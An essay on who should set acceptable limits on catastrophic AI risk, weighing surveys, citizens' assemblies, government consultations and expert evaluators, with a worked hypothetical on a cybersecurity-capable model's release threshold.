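Daniel Fiorino's 1990 article on citizen participation in decisions about environmental risk gives three reasons for involving lay people. In a democracy, people should have some influence over decisions that affect them. Lay judgements about risk can be as sound as experts' judgements. And people are more likely to accept a decision if they had a part in it.

The first reason applies strongly to AI catastrophes. Refusing to use a chatbot does not protect someone from a pandemic that the chatbot helped to start, whereas refusing to fly avoids most of the danger of flying. There is a good argument against giving everyone at risk a veto, because nobody could then build anything dangerous, however useful. Governments already approve airports and chemical plants without the consent of every neighbour. But this does not show that the people at risk should have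 no say. People who would benefit from a model should also have a say, because excessive caution would deny them those benefits.

A related argument is that expertise cannot settle how much risk to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) identifies three choices that anyone setting a limit must make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Knowing how much a model would help a terrorist does not settle any of these choices.

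Economists and ethicists study such choices, and ordinary people's answers can be unstable. OpenAI's grant teams found that people's views often changed from one day to the next. Ethicists can help by showing people that two of their answers contradict each other, but they have no special authority to decide which answer should give way. The US National Research Council took a similar view in *Understanding Risk* (1996), which recommended that scientific analysis and discussion with affected people inform each other from the start.

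Companies also profit from the risks they judge, but this is mainly a reason to have an independent judge, who need not be a member of the public. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit instead of the manufacturers. Passengers do not vote on it, and few complain. Ziosi and colleagues report that the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour.

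An AI regulator would have a harder job than an aviation regulator. Passengers, airlines and manufacturers all want planes to land safely. An AI regulator would have to set a limit on catastrophic risk while people disagreed about how much the technology was worth to them, so being independent of the companies would not be enough to determine what the limit should be.

Fiorino's second reason, that outsiders may know things experts do not, is strong for smaller incidents, as the water utility example showed. It seems weaker for catastrophes, because almost nobody has experienced one, but outsiders may still know how much harm one would do. A nurse cannot estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a pathogen. She may know, though, that her hospital could run on paper records for two days but not two weeks, which affects how many people a cyberattack would kill. Experts who estimate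 only how often attacks succeed could badly misjudge the consequences.

### If the experts disagree

The most common objection to involving the public is that these questions are technical. Lay people cannot interpret the results of a test for whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons, and an articulate speaker may mislead them. But experts also disagree widely about the risk. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher, considers it effectively zero.

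Average estimates are high enough that the disagreement matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks they rated had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual.

A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, such as from a pandemic, or more than $100 billion in damage, such as insurers' losses from a cyberattack that killed nobody. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also includes vast intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Anyone who set a single limit for deaths and financial damage would be deciding how much money a life is worth, and experts' knowledge of AI does not qualify them to decide that for everyone else.

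So far, experts and organised groups have also done most of the work on limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop, with participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. They were sensible people to ask for a first draft, but none had a mandate from the public.

The disagreement among experts weakens the case for leaving everything to them, but it is also a problem for the proposed division of work. If specialists' estimates of how dangerous a model is differ by more than a factor of ten, they may be unable to say whether the model meets a limit, no matter who chose it.

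### What people say they would accept

The most direct recent evidence is an Australian survey of 933 people, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). In the survey, 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding twenty years to people's lives.

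These answers suggest that many people are much more cautious than the companies, but they do not establish a limit. If half of the respondents reject a 1 per cent risk even for enormous benefits, up to half might accept it, so almost any limit would leave a large group dissatisfied. Noetel's article also gives no time period for the 1 per cent. Spread evenly over the 75 years to 2100, the risk would be about 1 in 7,500 a year (author's own calculation). A 1 per cent risk in a single year would be 75 times as high, and a regulator would have to treat it differently.

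The delay question also assumes that waiting would reduce the risk. Respondents could choose a tenfold reduction in exchange for a ten-year delay. Nobody knows whether a delay in one country would reduce the risk or simply let another country go first, and a person who would accept a delay that was certain to reduce the risk might not accept one without that certainty.

In the same survey, 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million and says the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 300 people per plane, that is roughly 550,000 deaths a year, compared with about 150 in commercial aviation. But the AI figure must be an average that includes rare, enormous disasters, which HSE treated separately from everyday accidents.

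People may also readily say yes to aviation-level safety when the question mentions no downside. The questions that offered something in return are better evidence, and respondents favored safety on those too. Noetel uses the survey to argue for stronger regulation, so it would help if researchers with other views repeated it.

Surveys about how likely people think a catastrophe is do not show how much risk they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, whereas the median among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. People whose estimates differ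 this much might still want the same limit, such as one in a million.

If the public set priorities, governments might also neglect existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised them most, and messages about existential risk mobilised them least, in every demographic group. A government that followed these results could spend its whole AI safety budget on employment and schools.

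The Australian survey suggests that people may be unmoved by talk of extinction and still want a very low risk of it when asked directly. The message test measured what makes people act, which is useful to campaigners but is weak evidence of how much danger people would tolerate.

### What assemblies have discussed

Surveys record quick answers, so the natural next step is to give people time and evidence. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar forums of randomly selected people worldwide. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises research finding that such groups deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by how elites present an issue. The last finding is encouraging because companies would have more money and better speakers than their critics at any assembly on AI.

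Several recent exercises have covered AI.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 randomly selected residents | AI and society in general |
| US Deliberative Poll, October 2025 | 202 people across the country and 52 from Colorado, compared with control groups | Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries | Democracy, with AI as one of many topics |
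| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, 2026 | 99 stakeholders, for one day | Skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight |

The Swiss exercise came closest to showing what the general public thinks about AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the assembly's members made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organisers also surveyed 734 residents of the region. A company could adopt every proposal in those three areas and still not know how small the chance of a disaster should be before it releases a model.

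The American poll was even further from the subject. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that Colorado's law concerns predictive algorithms, not generative AI. The poll's focus made sense, since legislators were considering such rules. Stanford's researchers have also worked on an industry forum about AI agents, where, according to Stanford University, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks. Lay people can evidently distinguish between levels of risk, but a preference for low-risk tasks does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

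None of these exercises appears to have asked participants what probability of catastrophe they would accept, so there is no good evidence on whether deliberation would make people more or less cautious than the Australian respondents. Hearing about the possible benefits could make them less cautious, while learning how widely expert estimates differ could make them more so.

Interest in a permanent body is growing. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent UK citizens' assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from the one-day stakeholder event in the table, so organised interests proposed it on the public's behalf.

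### Secrecy, speed and the choice of sample

If a panel learned exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards, one careless or malicious member could pass the method on. This is a strong reason not to give 150 members of the public the full test results. But a panel needs much less detail to set a general limit. Members could learn that safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts but not how the others succeeded, and an independent reviewer with full access could confirm the figure. They would have to trust the reviewer, as readers of METR's redacted reports already do.

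Speed is a more difficult problem. DemocracyNext concedes that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale. The French climate convention brought together 150 people for seven long weekends, and the recent European panel took three months. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay by a supporter of random selection, replies that a panel can reconvene very quickly. That may be true of a standing panel, which could answer a follow-up question within days if its members already knew the subject and were available. A new panel would take longer because its members would have to be taught the subject first, which is another reason to set general limits in advance, as HSE did.

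It is also unclear who should be on the panel. The Swiss organisers obtained 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, balanced by age and sex, and ended up with 40 members. Assemblies usually choose members by lot from the people who reply to an invitation. People who give up several weekends to discuss AI probably differ from people who ignore the invitation, even if the final group has the right mix of ages and incomes.

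A sample of one country also leaves out most of the people at risk from a worldwide catastrophe. A commentary in Fortune (2023) imagined a global assembly running alongside local ones. The European panels show that randomly selected people can deliberate across many languages, but those panels had common institutions to advise, and a global assembly would have none with comparable authority.

A panel's imperfect sample is still a weak reason to leave the decision to a company, because OpenAI's chief executive and Anthropic's board represent the world's population less well than 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland do. Imperfect sampling is a stronger objection to the claim that a panel's verdict binds people in other countries, who had no chance of being on the panel.

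### When officials ask and do not listen

Consulting the public can make matters worse if it has no effect on decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, where an organisation gains credit for involving people while keeping the same control over them. An AI company could run an assembly on catastrophic risk, praise the participants for their thoughtfulness, and then release its model as planned. Critics would find it harder to object than if the company had not consulted anyone.

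Governments have a poor record of consulting the public too. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public consultations on AI in Australia, the United States and Colombia. It examines who took part, what materials each government supplied, how widely it advertised the consultation, and whether it showed that it had used any of the answers.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
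|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Models with openly available weights | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Comment period | About two months, 2023 | About five weeks, 2024 | Just over a week, 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36 per cent of published submissions | Individuals, 74 per cent | Academics, 57.5 per cent |
| Account of how officials used the comments | Interim response linking some concerns to measures | No explanation of how comments influenced the report | Claim that comments improved the text, with no changes marked |

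The Colombian ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure as the draft. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant ones. The team could have done this in six days, since there were only 73 responses, but nobody who commented could check. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which would deter almost anyone without a professional interest in the subject.

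Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia. Its officials also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants, and in their interim response they linked a new temporary expert group to public feedback. But the main visible effect of that feedback was to involve more specialists.

The study covers three consultations from 2023 and 2024. Officials did not ask people to set a level of acceptable risk in any of them, so the study cannot show how an assembly with a clear mandate would fare. It shows that low turnout and vague feedback are normal when officials make no special effort. A company has even less reason to make that effort because voters cannot remove its executives.

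Some critics see this as a reason to leave the decision to elected governments, which can pass and enforce laws. Voters can also remove a government that gets it wrong, though perhaps only after a catastrophe. The argument is strong, but an election combines hundreds of issues, so nobody can tell from the result whether voters would accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

Trust in governments is also low. In Noetel's survey, 74 per cent of respondents worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think AI regulation is urgent, but that in one survey they trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry. Rose uses such findings to argue for more public involvement, though they could equally support an independent agency staffed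 by specialists.

A legislature and an assembly can also work together, as they did in Ireland. The assembly would study a question that most voters have no time for, and the legislature would decide whether to turn its answer into law. Legislators who rejected the recommendation would have to defend their decision in public. This would avoid the main weakness of a company's consultation, because the legislature would be accountable to the people who advised it.

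### Dividing the work between the public and experts

The idea that the public sets limits and experts test models could also apply to model behaviour. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and developers would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would analyse the candidate constitutions before the council chose, and would also study how models trained on them performed.

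Even here the two jobs overlap. The center would check that no candidate posed "undue risks", which requires someone to decide which risks are undue. If the center's staff decided this, they would make a value judgement before the council had seen the options.

OpenAI's release of Astra in September 2026, two days after it named the model Critical for cybersecurity, shows how the division might work for catastrophic risk. Suppose a citizens' panel had recommended a year earlier that the chance of any one model contributing to a severe cyberattack must stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and a legislature had adopted that limit. "Severe" could be defined as OpenAI defines it, with harm such as thousands of deaths.

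Evaluators cannot measure that chance directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using such limits mainly to set thresholds for capabilities, which testers can check. With invented figures, the specialists might reason as follows. About 200 groups a year would try to use the model for a major attack. If the safeguards failed, 2 per cent of them would succeed, and 1 in 4,000 successful attacks would be severe. If *f* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, the yearly risk is approximately

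200 × *f* × 0.02 × 1/4,000 = *f*/1,000

For the risk to stay below 1 in 10,000, *f* must be less than 10 per cent, which means the safeguards must stop more than nine attempts in ten. This gives testers a way to apply the public's limit. The division of work has gone well so far, because the panel needed no knowledge of cybersecurity and the testers did not have to decide how much danger society should accept.

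It breaks down when the testers disagree. Suppose three qualified teams estimate *f* at 1, 5 and 50 per cent. The middle estimate gives a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. The average, about 19 per cent, gives roughly 1 in 5,400, which exceeds it. Whether Astra may go on sale then depends on how the regulator combines the estimates. That choice determines whether the company or the public gets the benefit of the doubt, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* counts the treatment of uncertainty among the value judgements.

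The other invented figures are just as uncertain, and a company that wanted to pass could choose favourable ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that limits may encourage artificially low estimates. The people who apply the limit therefore need to be independent of OpenAI and to have access to the model well before its release. Two days would not be enough; the EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, so OpenAI would have had to hand over a nearly finished Astra by early August.

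Another difficulty is deciding what to compare the model with. If a competitor had already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers would probably use that one, so Astra would add little risk. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in such a case if it confirms that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, announces the change and stays more protective than the competitor. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that considering only added risk can lead to "risk creep", in which many small additions build up into a large danger. A fixed limit avoids this, but it could keep a careful company's model off the market while a careless company's model remained available. People who live with the total risk might reasonably want a say in which method the regulator uses, although most of them would see it as a question for specialists.

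The limit also doesn't account for Astra's benefits. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help attackers exploit them or hospitals repair them. If the best estimate were 1 in 9,000, slightly over the limit, a strict regulator would block the release and some hospitals would keep flaws they could have fixed. The panel could have allowed exceptions in advance, but it could hardly have foreseen how useful this model would be to these hospitals. Ziosi and colleagues treat such trade-offs as a problem for developers, ethicists and decision theorists and do not mention the public, even though the trade-offs depend on values at least as much as the limit does.

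A workable version would therefore need more contact between the panel and the specialists. The panel would choose the limit and decide what counts as severe harm, whether to count total or added risk, and how to treat disagreement among evaluators. Specialists would first explain what each choice would mean for real models. When a model came close to the limit, the regulator could put the remaining question to a standing panel, worded so that it revealed nothing useful to attackers.

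The rule for handling disagreement among evaluators would be the hardest to write. A cautious panel might refuse any release if a single qualified evaluator put the risk above the limit. Expert estimates range from LeCun's to Yampolskiy's, so that rule could block every frontier model, while a rule that relied on the most optimistic evaluator could let all of them through.
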